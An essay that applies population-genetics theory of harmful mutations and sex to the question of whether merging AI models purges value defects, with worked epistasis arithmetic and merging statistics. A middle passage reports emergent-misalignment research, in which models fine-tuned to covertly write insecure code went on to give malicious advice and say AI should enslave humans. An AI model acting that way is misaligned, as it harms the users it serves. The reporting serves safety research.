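# How value defects in AI models interact, and when merging models removes them

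## Harmful mutations, merged models and what it means for defects to interact

Most mutations that affect an organism harm it, and new ones arise in every generation, so a population that lasts must keep losing the harmful ones. In the 1980s the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov proposed the deterministic mutation hypothesis, which holds that sexual reproduction helps remove harmful mutations, provided that they do more damage together than expected from their separate effects.

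AI developers face a similar problem. They make most new models by altering old ones, and an alteration can leave a model with worse values than its parent had. Standard software also lets anyone merge two altered models into a third. Whether repeated merging and selection would remove bad values from a population of models, or only pass them between models, may well depend on Kondrashov's condition. This is a conjecture by analogy, and no known study has tested the whole hypothesis on the values of AI models, though biologists have tested it in organisms and machine-learning researchers have run experiments that bear on parts of it.

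### Mutation, selection and recombination

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Geneticists write U for the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. Fitness is an organism's expected number of descendants. Carriers of a harmful mutation have lower fitness, so the mutation becomes rarer over time, a process called selection. Because new mutations keep arriving, the population is never entirely free of them, and the resulting loss in average fitness is called its mutational load.

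Without sex, a child inherits all of its parent's mutations, plus any new ones it acquires. Recombination breaks up these combinations. Suppose two parents have a single set of genes each, and each carries two harmful mutations that the other lacks. If the child draws every gene at random from one parent or the other, it has a one in sixteen chance of inheriting none of the four mutations and the same chance of inheriting all of them. An asexual parent with two mutations almost never produces a child with none. Nor does it produce a child with all four, whose early death would remove four harmful mutations from the population at once. How much the population gains from the wider spread in mutation counts that recombination produces depends on how harmful the four mutations are in combination, which is the subject of Kondrashov's condition.

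A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data, and the new model inherits most of what the old one had. In the proposed analogy, an unwanted change that fine-tuning leaves in the weights corresponds to a harmful mutation. People keeping some models and dropping others corresponds to selection, and a model's fitness is the chance that someone keeps it, copies it or merges it again. Model merging, which builds a new model from the weights of two or more trained ones without further training, corresponds to recombination.

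Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, lists such correspondences and grades each by its evidence. He pairs recombination with merging and supports this with experiments on language models. The entries closest to Kondrashov's hypothesis have weaker support. His evidence that merging models with entangled skills harms the merged model comes only from an idealised simulation, and he labels this a hypothesis for large language models. He also compares the irreversible losses of models trained on their own output with the decay of asexual lineages, but he does not model the recurring mutations that drive that decay in organisms.

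Fine-tuning errors may also not resemble mutations very closely. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found some lines of descent nearly 40 generations deep. They liken merging to sexual reproduction with two or more parents, but set merges aside to study fine-tuning alone. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random mutation would not produce. Fine-tuning seems to push models in common directions. The resemblance was in metadata, such as licences, languages and task labels, so it is not direct evidence about weights, let alone values. But if defects also arise in common directions, two parents will often bring the same defect to a merge, and shuffling then cannot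 produce a child without it.

### How merging works, and how common it is

The usual methods need parents that share a base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why with an inequality. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two parents, and let the loss be the error that training tries to reduce. Then

loss((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

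where K caps how sharply the loss can curve. In words, the model halfway between two parents can be worse than their average only by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between them. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a short way, so siblings lie close together. Models that developers trained separately from scratch lie far apart, and there is a further obstacle. The hidden units of a network can stand in any order without changing what it computes, so the fortieth unit of one model need not do the job of the fortieth unit of another, and an average of the two mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly preserves the order. In that respect models with a common base are like members of one species.

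Weight averaging takes the plain or weighted mean of the parents' weights. In a plain average of two parents, a change made in only one of them reaches the child at half strength. We can call this strength the dose, where 1 is the strength in the original parent, so a defect from only one of the two parents has a dose of 0.5 in the child.

In task arithmetic, a task vector is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. Task vectors can be scaled and added, so a merge of two parents is θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂). Setting α to ½ gives the plain average of the parents' weights, while setting it to 1 applies both parents' changes in full. Task vectors can also be subtracted. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), cites an example in which subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic data makes the base model less toxic.

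TIES is a refinement for parents whose changes conflict. It removes the smaller changes from each task vector. Where the parents would move a weight in opposite directions, it picks one sign and drops the changes with the opposite sign.

People often merge adapters, which are small sets of trained weights (usually of a type called LoRA) that sit on top of a frozen base model. Gilestro compares the base to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes. People can average two adapters for the same base as they would whole models, without changing the base.

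In a part-swapping merge, the child takes each layer, module or adapter whole from one parent or the other, without averaging. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes hybrids that join a slice of layers from the Llama 2 base model to a slice from its chat-tuned descendant. They were made with MergeKit, a common merging toolkit whose "passthrough" method leaves the weights in each slice unchanged. Part-swapping is a closer analogue of sex than averaging is, because organisms pass on their genes whole. Averaging is more like the way many biologists before Mendel thought heredity worked, by blending the parents.

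Merged models are a small share of downloads but a much larger share of entries on one public leaderboard. The pool of possible parents is very large. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring kinship between language models, counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation. In March Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone, including fine-tunes, merges and other kinds. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had annotators classify 2,875 of the most popular models, and merged ones accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Laufer and colleagues likewise found merging "considerably more rare" than other ways of deriving a model. But Crisostomi estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard,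 which ranks models by benchmark score.

These figures are compatible. Merging takes very little computing power, sometimes not even a graphics processor, and an easy way to gain a few points will attract people who are competing for them. If so, merging has been most popular where people select models by tests of skill, which is not an encouraging place to look for the removal of bad values. The counts also leave out merging inside companies. According to Crisostomi, industrial developers often average several fine-tuned versions of one model to get their best-performing model.

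### Value defects

A value defect is a heritable change in a model that makes it act against the values its developers intended. One example is a tendency to give harmful advice. "Heritable" means that the change is in the weights, so the model's copies and offspring can inherit it. Bad behaviour caused only by a prompt doesn't count, because the prompt doesn't change the weights. The definition concerns what a model does and leaves open whether it has values in any richer sense.

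A lost skill is a different kind of flaw from a value defect. A model fine-tuned on legal documents may get worse at arithmetic, which its developers will regret, but a wrong sum doesn't go against their values. The distinction matters because most research on merging is about skills. Gilestro, for example, scores his language models by the share of questions they answer correctly. In such work dilution is usually harmful, since averaging several specialist models may leave each specialism too weak to be useful. A value defect is typically something that fine-tuning has added, so diluting it could help. Selection also works differently, because a lost skill lowers the scores people use to choose models, while a value defect may not.

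The best-studied value defect in the laboratory is broad misalignment, also called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. Some of the answers contained malicious advice or the opinion that AI should enslave human beings, although the training data contained nothing of the sort. In a control experiment, the training data had the same insecure code, but the users in the data had asked for it for a computer security class. The broad effect did not appear. Something about the original setting, a helper quietly harming the person it was supposed to help, had therefore carried over to other subjects. Neither the insecure code by itself nor a loss of programming skill had caused the effect.

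Later researchers have produced the same effect with other narrow data and smaller models. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, use adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and describe the standard way of scoring the defect. A judge, normally another language model, rates each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but its alignment rating falls below a threshold, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Counting only coherent answers roughly separates value defects from lost skills, because a merge cannot raise the misalignment rate merely by making the model incoherent.

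The medical and financial adapters raise a difficulty for any analogy with genes, because it is unclear whether they carry two defects or two copies of one. Their training data differ, and each produces its own narrow bad behaviour, but both lead to the same broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier work in which such misalignment was concentrated along one common direction in the models' internal activity. A geneticist can usually distinguish two mutations by their locations in the genome, but whether two defects in models count as distinct may depend on which behaviour one measures. A study of how two defects interact should therefore check that they are distinct.

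### When two defects interact

Geneticists call the interaction epistasis: the joint effect of two changes departs from what their separate effects predict. A prediction needs a rule for combining the separate effects, and for fitness the customary rule is multiplication. If each of two mutations cuts fitness by a tenth, and neither makes any difference to what the other does, a carrier of both should have 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of normal fitness. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and gives the usual measure,

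ε = ln w₁₂ − ln w₁ − ln w₂ + ln w₀

where w₀ is fitness with neither change, w₁ and w₂ are fitness with one of them, and w₁₂ is fitness with both. If ε is zero the changes are additive on the log scale. Suppose the double mutant's fitness turns out to be 0.70 where the rule predicted 0.81. Then ε is about −0.15, and the mutations are synergistic: worse together than predicted. At 0.88 it would be about +0.08, and they would be antagonistic, less bad together than predicted. Kondrashov's hypothesis requires synergy.

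The sign of epistasis is often confusing because it depends on whether fitness or harm is measured. Most geneticists call synergy between harmful mutations negative epistasis, because the double mutant's fitness is lower than predicted. Someone who measures harm instead, such as the number of misaligned answers, finds more of it than predicted and may well call the same interaction positive. "Synergistic" and "antagonistic" are safer terms, provided that they always refer to the harm.

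A worse problem is that the choice of scale can change whether two defects count as synergistic or antagonistic, and not only the sign convention. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, either of two defects alone raises the rate to 10%, and both together raise it to 50%. On the rate scale, each defect adds nine percentage points, so the prediction for both is 19%. The actual rate is much higher, so the defects look strongly synergistic. But statisticians often prefer to analyse rates as odds, because rates have a ceiling at 100% and odds do not. Either defect alone raises the odds of a misaligned answer elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Two elevenfold rises would bring the odds to 11:9, a rate of 55%. The actual rate is a little lower, so the defects are slightly antagonistic on the log-odds scale.

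Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the data favours one scale over the other. The choice depends on how the answer will be used. Kondrashov's hypothesis is about the composition of a population after selection, and selection changes that composition according to ratios of fitness, so the relevant scale is log fitness. If ε is negative on that scale, selection by itself makes harmful changes occur together less often than they would by chance. Geneticists call this negative linkage disequilibrium, and the benefit of recombination in Kondrashov's theory comes from undoing it. For models, fitness means fitness under the selection rule that people actually use.

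How two defects interact can depend on the selection rule, even when the four models being compared (with neither defect, either one, or both) stay the same. Suppose a developer measures every model's misalignment rate, then keeps 90% of the models below some cut-off and 10% of those above it. With the cut-off at 30%, either defect alone has no effect on a model's chance of being kept, but the two together lower it from 90% to 10%. With the cut-off at 5%, one defect is enough to lower the chance to 10%, and the second has no further effect.

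| Scale | Neither defect | Either one | Both, predicted | Both, actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of misaligned answers | 1% | 10% | 19% | 50% | Strongly synergistic |
| Log-odds of a misaligned answer (shown as rates) | 1% | 10% | 55% | 50% | Slightly antagonistic |
| Log fitness, cut-off at 30% (shown as chance of survival) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | Strongly synergistic (ε ≈ −2.2) |
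| Log fitness, cut-off at 5% (shown as chance of survival) | 90% | 10% | 1% | 10% | Strongly antagonistic (ε ≈ +2.2) |

If the developer instead chose models by a mathematics test on which all four did equally well, ε would be zero however the defects interacted in behaviour, and selection would remove neither defect. Experiments on misaligned models usually report rates of misaligned answers. Applying Kondrashov's hypothesis to these rates also requires an account of who keeps which models and why, which is easy to leave out.

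A hidden defect is also easy to mistake for an absent one. A defect is purged when selection removes it from the population of models. If averaging only shrinks the change that causes the defect until the defect no longer shows, the defect is masked, and a later merge with a model that carries the same change may bring it back. The question is therefore whether value defects interact in the way that lets recombination purge them, under the rules people actually use to keep and merge models.

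## Why recombination purges mutations when they are worse together

In 1966 Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama found that sexual populations have a lower mutational load than asexual ones if harmful mutations are synergistic. Building on their work, Kondrashov (1982) proposed in *Selection against harmful mutations in large sexual and asexual populations* that this effect is the main reason sexual reproduction persists. He thought synergy was likely, and cited a guess by the zoologist Ernst Mayr that if three harmful genes each lower fitness by 1%, an animal with all three might lose perhaps 10%, not 3%. The mechanism requires only two mutations and can be followed with arithmetic.

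### Two mutations, two rounds of selection

Consider a very large population in which each individual has a single set of genes and a harmful mutation can occur at either of two sites. At the start, a quarter of the population has neither mutation, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter both. Individuals with neither mutation have a fitness of 1, and those with one have 0.9. If the mutations didn't interact, the double mutant would have 0.81, as before. In this example they are synergistic, and the double mutant has 0.6.

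Selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness. Dividing the results by the average fitness, (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/4 = 0.85, makes the new shares add up to one. The mutation-free type goes from 25% to 0.25/0.85 = 29.4%, each single mutant to 26.5%, and the double mutant to 17.6%. Each mutation is now present in 26.5% + 17.6% = 44.1% of the population, down from 50%.

If the two mutations still occurred independently, 0.441² = 19.5% of individuals would have both and 31.2% would have neither. Both of these types are rarer than that, and the single mutants are commoner. Linkage disequilibrium, D, puts a number on the discrepancy:

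D = (neither × both) − (first only × second only) = 0.294 × 0.176 − 0.265 × 0.265 ≈ −0.018

Selection depends on differences in fitness, and these are smaller when a population is bunched in the middle of the fitness range. Recombination spreads the population out again. Suppose it makes the two mutations fully independent before a second round of selection. The frequency of each mutation then falls to 38.8%, compared with 39.3% without recombination. This is because double mutants, which are the least fit, become more common, and each one that dies removes two mutations. One generation of mating makes the mutations only partly independent. *Mutation and the evolution of recombination* (Barton, 2010), a review of the theory, explains that it halves D between sites on different chromosomes. The frequency would then be 39.0%.

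If the double mutant instead has a fitness of 0.9, the second mutation does no further harm, which is a case of antagonism. One round of selection then gives a D of about +0.007. The mutation-free and double-mutant types are more common than expected by chance, so shuffling narrows the spread of mutation counts instead of widening it, and selection then removes slightly fewer mutations. If the double mutant has a fitness of 0.81, D is zero and shuffling has no effect.

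| | Double mutant at 0.6 (synergistic) | At 0.81 (no interaction) | At 0.9 (antagonistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D after round one | −0.018 | 0 | +0.007 |
| Mutation frequency after round two, no shuffling | 39.3% | 44.8% | 47.23% |
| Mutation frequency after round two, full shuffling in between | 38.8% | 44.8% | 47.26% |
| Average fitness going into round two, no shuffling | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.9270 |
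| Average fitness going into round two, full shuffling | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.9264 |

The last two rows show that recombination immediately lowers average fitness in the synergistic case, from 0.876 to 0.873. In effect, it turns two single mutants, each with fitness 0.9, into a mutation-free individual with fitness 1 and a double mutant with fitness 0.6, which lowers their total from 1.8 to 1.6. Without further recombination, the recombined population still has lower average fitness than the unrecombined one in rounds three and four, but overtakes it in round five. In the antagonistic case, recombination also lowers average fitness immediately, and the population never makes up the loss.

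Offspring examined right after recombination can therefore be a poor guide to its later effects. If the same is true of merged models, a developer who tests only the first generation of merges could find that their values are worse on average and stop merging, even though several more rounds would have improved them.

### Why synergy does not help a large asexual population

Real genomes have many sites, and new mutations keep arising. Without sex, the average fitness of a large population settles at e^(−U) times the fitness of its best surviving type, no matter how the mutations interact. With U = 1, the average is 36.8% of that type's fitness.

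If new mutations arrive at random, with an average of U per offspring, a fraction e^(−U) of offspring receive none. In an asexual population, only parents of the best type can produce offspring of the best type, and only when those offspring receive no new mutations. To keep its share of the population, the best type must therefore have e^U times the average fitness, regardless of how mutations combine to affect fitness.

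Kondrashov, who credits a version of the proof to Yu. G. Zarhin, gives an extreme case called threshold selection. Individuals with fewer than k mutations are all equally fit, and those with k or more die. In time, every surviving member of an asexual population carries exactly k − 1 mutations. Any new mutation is then fatal, so a fraction e^(−U) of the offspring again survive. The load is therefore the same as with no interaction between mutations, even though the synergy is nearly as strong as it could be.

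### The load in a large sexual population

Let n be the number of harmful mutations in an individual, and suppose that log fitness falls as a power of n:

ln w = −c n^g

The constant c determines how harmful mutations are in general, and g determines how they interact. When g is 1, each mutation cuts fitness by the same proportion, so there is no interaction. When g is above 1, each further mutation cuts fitness by a larger proportion than the last, which is called synergy. When g is below 1, each further mutation cuts it by a smaller proportion, which is called antagonism.

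Mutation adds U mutations per individual in every generation, so at equilibrium selection has to remove U. When selection is weak, the number it removes is the variance of n across the population multiplied by the marginal cost, meaning the drop in log fitness that one more mutation causes. If the average individual has m mutations, the marginal cost there is c g m^(g−1). Free recombination scatters mutations among individuals almost independently, which makes the variance about equal to the mean. Peck, Waxman and Welch (2012), in *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination*, rely on the same approximation. So

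m × c g m^(g−1) = U, and therefore c m^g = U/g

But c m^g is just the amount of log fitness that an average individual has lost, and under weak selection the log of average fitness is close to that. Hence

ln(average fitness) ≈ −U/g with sex, and −U without it.

The constant c has dropped out. The harm each mutation does individually affects how many mutations the population carries but not, to this approximation, how much fitness it loses.

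| g | Interaction | Average fitness with sex, U = 1 | Without sex, U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Synergistic | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 1 | None | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | Antagonistic | 0.135 | 0.368 |

Suppose three sexual populations have U = 1, one for each row of the table, and c is set so that individuals in all three carry ten mutations on average. Selection must then be equally strong at that point, so one more mutation lowers fitness by about 10% in each population. The total loss of log fitness from the first ten mutations differs. With g = 2, each mutation does more harm than the one before, and the total is 0.5. With g = 1, each lowers log fitness by the same amount, and the total is 1. With g = 0.5, the early mutations do the most harm, and the total is 2. Selection clears mutations out because of the harm each additional one does, and under synergy that harm can be large while the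 total loss is small.

An asexual population benefits less from this because selection has reduced its variance in the number of mutations. Setting its load to U in the same balance gives a variance of m/g, which is half the mean when g = 2. At the value of c that gave a mean of ten mutations with sex, the asexual mean would have to reach about fourteen before selection removed one mutation per generation. With antagonism, the asexual population's variance is above the mean, and it ends up fitter than the sexual population.

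Simulated populations agree with the formula fairly well. Redfield and Soucy (2018), in *Evolution of Bacterial Gene Transfer Agents*, simulated bacteria that exchange DNA through virus-like particles, with U = 1 and the same family of fitness curves. With g = 1, average fitness settled at 0.3678 with or without exchange. When they left out the deaths of the cells that produce the particles, exchange raised average fitness at g = 1.2 and 1.5 and lowered it at 0.8. Their bacteria exchanged only a fraction of the genome, so the simulations test the direction of the effect but not its full size.

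Kondrashov's tables allow a closer check. He gave an individual with n mutations a fitness of 1 − (n/k)^a, for which the same balance of mutation and selection gives a predicted average fitness of a/(a + U). For U = 2, that is 0.333 when a = 1 and 0.5 when a = 2. With k = 80, Kondrashov computed 0.318 and 0.474, compared with 0.135 for asexuals. The fit is worse for small k, where single mutations do a lot of damage and selection is no longer weak. When a = 1, the prediction becomes 1/(1 + U), which Bergen derived by a different method in *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* (2015).

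Mutations that each subtract the same amount of fitness are synergistic on the log scale, even though they appear not to interact. If fitness falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8 and so on, each loss of 0.1 is a larger share of the fitness that remains. Recombination therefore lowers the load. A researcher who finds that harms add up may have found enough synergy for Kondrashov's argument to apply.

In *Mutation-selection balance and the evolutionary advantage of sex and recombination* (1990), Brian Charlesworth used a different curve, with log fitness a quadratic function of the number of mutations, n, and reached the same ordering. With synergy, asexual populations had the lowest fitness, and the fitness of sexual populations rose with the number of chromosomes and the amount of recombination on each. Antagonism reversed all of these results.

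A little recombination gives most of the benefit. Kondrashov (1984), in *Deleterious mutations as an evolutionary factor. 1. The advantage of recombination*, modelled a genome with one chromosome under threshold selection, with U = 2 and k = 20. Average fitness was 0.135 when parental chromosomes never exchanged material. A single exchange point per mating raised it to 0.619, and free recombination raised it only slightly further, to 0.662. If the analogy with merging holds this far, a child model that took its layers from two parents in a few large blocks might also get most of the benefit.

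### Strong synergy and uneven synergy

Recombination evolves only if the genes that cause it spread, and those genes may not spread even when recombination would lower the population's mutation load. In *Deleterious Mutations, Variable Epistatic Interactions, and the Evolution of Recombination*, Otto and Feldman (1997) modeled a gene that controls how often two other sites recombine. When single mutants had a fitness of 0.9 and the controlling gene was inherited independently of the two sites, a variant that increased recombination spread only if the double mutant's fitness was between 0.78 and 0.81. When single mutants had a fitness of 0.99, the range was 0.9798 to 0.9801.

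The upper limit is the point where synergy ends. The lower limit exists because a gene that breaks up combinations immediately produces less fit offspring. The gene is also inherited independently, so it is soon separated from the good combinations it helped to make. In the two-site example, the double mutant's fitness of 0.6 is well below the lower limit. Shuffling lowers the frequency of mutations there, but a gene for more shuffling would die out.

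Only part of this problem applies to model merging. People decide whether to merge models, so no gene for merging has to spread. Strong synergy therefore doesn't prevent merging by itself, but people who judge a merge by its immediate scores would be discouraged by the same short-term loss that eliminates a gene for recombination.

Uneven synergy is harder to overcome. Nick Barton showed in 1995 that selection on a gene that increases recombination combines a long-term advantage and a short-term disadvantage. The advantage depends on the average interaction between mutations, and only synergy contributes to it. The disadvantage depends on the squares of the interactions, so synergy and antagonism both add to it. Recombination can therefore be disadvantageous even when mutations are synergistic on average, if some pairs are strongly synergistic and others strongly antagonistic.

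Otto and Feldman calculated how high the mutation rate U must be for free recombination to be favoured, using a curve fitted to data from fruit flies and measuring each interaction relative to the separate effects of the two mutations. If all pairs interact equally, U must exceed 0.288. The threshold rises to 0.442 if the variance of the interactions is as large as their average, ignoring the sign, and to 0.905 if the variance is twice the average. If it is three times the average, no mutation rate is high enough. They expected real interactions to vary a good deal, since two mutations in the same biochemical pathway should affect each other more than two in different ones. Interactions between value defects may well vary too, with pairs that share a mechanism behaving differently from pairs that do not. An average over a handful of pairs would then be a poor guide.

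Whether an experiment finds synergy also depends on how many mutations its subjects already carry. Peck and colleagues studied populations in which the first several mutations do nothing and each later one cuts fitness by a fixed proportion, so the synergy occurs only at the point where mutations start to do harm. When the mutation rate is high, nearly every individual is already past that point, and an experimenter who adds mutations to ordinary individuals finds no interaction. Sexual populations are still fitter than asexual ones, by a factor of e^(sK) if the first K mutations are harmless and each later one lowers log fitness by s. In one of their examples, each later mutation reduced fitness by about 5% and the sexual population was about 65% fitter, which matches the formula for K = 10. They concede that for asexuals such results apply only to very large populations.

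There is also no general reason to expect synergy. Barton notes that models of metabolism give mixed results. He finds no clear theoretical support for the possibility that organisms generally have a safety margin that absorbs the first few faults and then fails.

### Selection has to act on the damage

Synergy can also come from the rule that decides who reproduces, as in the earlier example of the 30% cut-off. The extreme case is truncation selection, where only the fittest fraction of a population breeds. Barton calls this the most efficient way to eliminate harmful mutations. In his example, a sexual population copes with a mutation rate of U = 10 while a fifth of its members survive selection. An asexual population with the same mutation rate would have an average fitness of e^(−10), or about 0.005% of the best type's.

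A developer who ranks models and keeps the top fifth is applying truncation selection. This could create the synergy even if the defects do not interact in behaviour, provided the developer ranks models by total damage. Kondrashov considered a related rule, under which every individual with more than the average number of mutations dies. The number of mutations then approached a limit in a sexual population but grew without end in an asexual one, because the cutoff rose with the average.

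Selection removes harmful mutations less effectively when it ranks individuals on another trait as well. Barton modelled truncation selection on the sum of a useful trait and the number of harmful mutations, again with U = 10 and a fifth surviving. Individuals with high values of the trait tended to carry more mutations, because the trait helped them survive despite the mutations. The trait also improved more slowly than it would have if selection had acted on it alone. Similarly, if an AI developer selects models on a combined score for skill and safety, the most capable models could carry the most value defects. A score that left out safety, like the mathematics test described earlier, would not purge the defects at all.

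### Whether mutation rates are high enough

The hypothesis can explain why sex persists only if purging mutations makes up for a twofold disadvantage in reproduction. An asexual female has only daughters, whereas a sexual female of the same fertility also has sons, who bear no young. An asexual clone should therefore double its share of the population in each generation.

Under the power law, the advantage of sex is the ratio of the two average fitnesses, e^(U(1 − 1/g)). For g = 2, it reaches two when U is about 1.4. Even if sex removed the whole load, the advantage would be at most e^U, which exceeds two only when U exceeds 0.69. This is why biologists usually state the requirement as synergy together with a U near or above one (for example, Chasnov (2000), *Mutation-Selection Balance, Dominance and the Maintenance of Sex*).

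Early estimates fell on both sides of this level. Otto and Feldman listed minimum values of about a half for fruit flies and for several inbred flowering plants, one for humans, and 0.0002 for the bacterium *E. coli*. Then Keightley and Eyre-Walker (2000), in *Deleterious Mutations and the Evolution of Sex*, estimated mutation rates in protein-coding genes across a range of animals. They found that U rises with generation time and is probably far below one in short-lived species. Because these species also reproduce sexually, Keightley and Eyre-Walker concluded that purging harmful mutations does not maintain sex.

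Kondrashov had long argued that direct measurements of the mutation rate were too low. His argument in *Deleterious mutations as an evolutionary factor* depends on v = U/√k. Under threshold selection, √k is roughly the standard deviation of mutation number, so v measures how far new mutations shift the population each generation relative to its spread. He found that selection for recombination is negligible when v is below 0.35 and considerable when it is above 0.5. Above 2, at least 95% of offspring would have to die, which he thought was too many. The best fruit-fly data of the time, from experiments by Terumi Mukai, implied a v of only about 0.1.

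But Mukai had counted only deaths before adulthood, not longevity, mating success or fertility, and Kondrashov argued that including mutations that affect these would raise both the rate and the average harm. If a typical mutation costs 2 to 3% of fitness, U would have to be above 10 for v to exceed 0.5. He thought the evidence did not rule this out, but he did not say that it supported it. He later criticised Keightley and Eyre-Walker's methods, and they defended them. Their estimate covered only protein-coding genes, so harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome would add to it, but it was so far below one that they would have to add a lot to reach the rate Kondrashov's argument needs.

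A large U in some species would support Kondrashov more indirectly, because that species would need some way of bearing the load, and synergy combined with sex is one. Bergen cites an estimate of 2.2 for humans. Without interaction, average fitness would be e^(−2.2), or 0.11, and a woman would need about 18 children for the population to hold steady. If mutations subtracted equal amounts, average fitness would be about 0.31. Humans plainly manage with fewer than 18 children, but this does not show that synergy is the reason, because other mechanisms could reduce the load. For instance, selection might act on sperm and eggs, or survival and reproduction might depend on how an individual compares with others instead of with a mutation-free ideal.

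On balance, the objection seems to succeed against the hypothesis as a general explanation of sex. Barton judged that U may be large enough to explain high recombination rates in some organisms, but probably not in most. The objection is weaker against the claim that recombination purges mutations, which holds at any U, although purging matters less as U falls. For g = 2, recombination raises average fitness by about 5% when U is 0.1 and by 65% when U is 1. In AI models, U would be the average number of new value defects per model in each generation. Merging does not halve the parents' output, because both parents still exist afterwards and are easy to copy, so it might be worthwhile even for a gain far too small to maintain sex in a fly.

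### Small populations can gain without synergy

So far we have assumed a population so large that random fluctuations average out. In a finite population, recombination can help even when mutations do not interact.

One reason is Muller's ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller. In an asexual population whose mutations don't interact, the mutation-free type makes up a fraction e^(−U/s) of the population, where s is the amount by which each mutation reduces fitness. With U = 1 and s = 0.1 that is one individual in 22,000, and with s = 0.05 it is one in 485 million. A population of a few thousand will soon lose its mutation-free members by chance, and an asexual one cannot get them back, because exact reversals of mutations are too rare to matter. The best remaining type, with one mutation, is eventually lost too, and each such loss is called a click of the ratchet. Recombination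 can recreate the lost type. The ratchet also means that the asexual load of e^(−U) no longer holds, because its proof assumed that the best type survives.

A second reason is Hill–Robertson interference. In a finite population, chance makes some combinations of mutations more common than the frequencies of the individual mutations would predict. The resulting linkage disequilibrium (D) is equally likely to be positive or negative at first. If chance produces an excess of mutation-free individuals and double mutants, the large difference in fitness between them lets selection quickly replace the double mutants. If it produces an excess of the two single mutants, those have equal fitness, so neither displaces the other for a long time. Negative associations therefore last longer, and D becomes negative on average. Recombination then helps for much the same reason as it does under synergy,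 by restoring fitness differences for selection to act on.

Barton considers chance a more general source of negative linkage disequilibrium than synergy. He cites simulations that Peter Keightley and Sarah Otto published in 2006, in which interference among harmful mutations grew stronger as the number of genes increased. Calculations for two genes had suggested that such effects would be very weak. Barton describes the lack of a theory for many genes as an open problem.

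A developer might merge and select from only dozens of models, far fewer than the individuals in most natural populations. Value defects could disappear from such a small pool faster with part-swapping merges than with copying alone even if they were not synergistic, because the ratchet or interference can also give recombination this advantage. Only a direct measurement of how the defects combine would show whether Kondrashov's mechanism was responsible.

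## What tests in organisms and simulated organisms found

Several theories of sex predict that sexual populations carry fewer harmful mutations than asexual ones, so confirming this would not show which theory is right. Testing for synergy is more informative, because Kondrashov's hypothesis requires it. Arjan de Visser tested the hypothesis in his doctoral thesis, *Deleterious mutations and the evolution of sex* (1996), where he argued, roughly, that experiments on the evolution of sex should preferably test assumptions rather than predictions. He also pointed out that synergy slows Muller's ratchet. Evidence of synergy would therefore support Kondrashov's hypothesis and also weaken a rival explanation of sex.

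He could cite little evidence. Mukai had found rather weak synergy in the survival of fruit flies. Willis had found some synergy for pollen viability in the monkey flower, *Mimulus guttatus*, but none for three other components of fitness.

### Combining known mutations

The most direct test is to make organisms with known mutations, singly and together, and measure their fitness. Santiago Elena and Richard Lenski published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1997. They inserted pieces of DNA at random places in the genome of *E. coli* to make 225 genotypes with one, two or three mutations each. Average log fitness fell in almost a straight line as the number of mutations rose, with no sign of general synergy. They then made 27 recombinants, each combining two mutations whose separate effects they knew. Some pairs lowered fitness more than those separate effects predicted, and others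 lowered it less.

A straight line is compatible with strong interactions between individual pairs. Suppose that each mutation lowers log fitness by its own amount and that each pair adds its own interaction, ε. Averaged over many genotypes with n mutations each,

average ln w = −s̄n + ε̄n(n − 1)/2

where s̄ is the average cost of a single mutation and ε̄ is the average interaction. The line bends only if ε̄ differs from zero. If half of all pairs had an ε of −0.05 and the other half +0.05, the line would be perfectly straight, even if a single mutation cost only 0.03.

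Interactions that cancel out are worse for Kondrashov's hypothesis than no interactions, because they still add to the short-term disadvantage of recombination that Barton identified but bring no long-term benefit.

An average interaction too small to show up in such an experiment could still matter a great deal. Suppose every mutation lowers log fitness by 0.03 and every pair lowers it by a further 0.003. An organism with three mutations then has a fitness of 0.906, compared with 0.914 without the interaction, a difference that few experiments could detect. But in a large sexual population with U = 1, the mutation-selection balance described in the previous section gives each individual about 14 mutations on average, which form nearly a hundred pairs. Average fitness is then about 0.49, a third higher than the 0.37 of an asexual population. Elena and Lenski's straight line is therefore good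 evidence against strong general synergy in *E. coli*, but not against weak synergy.

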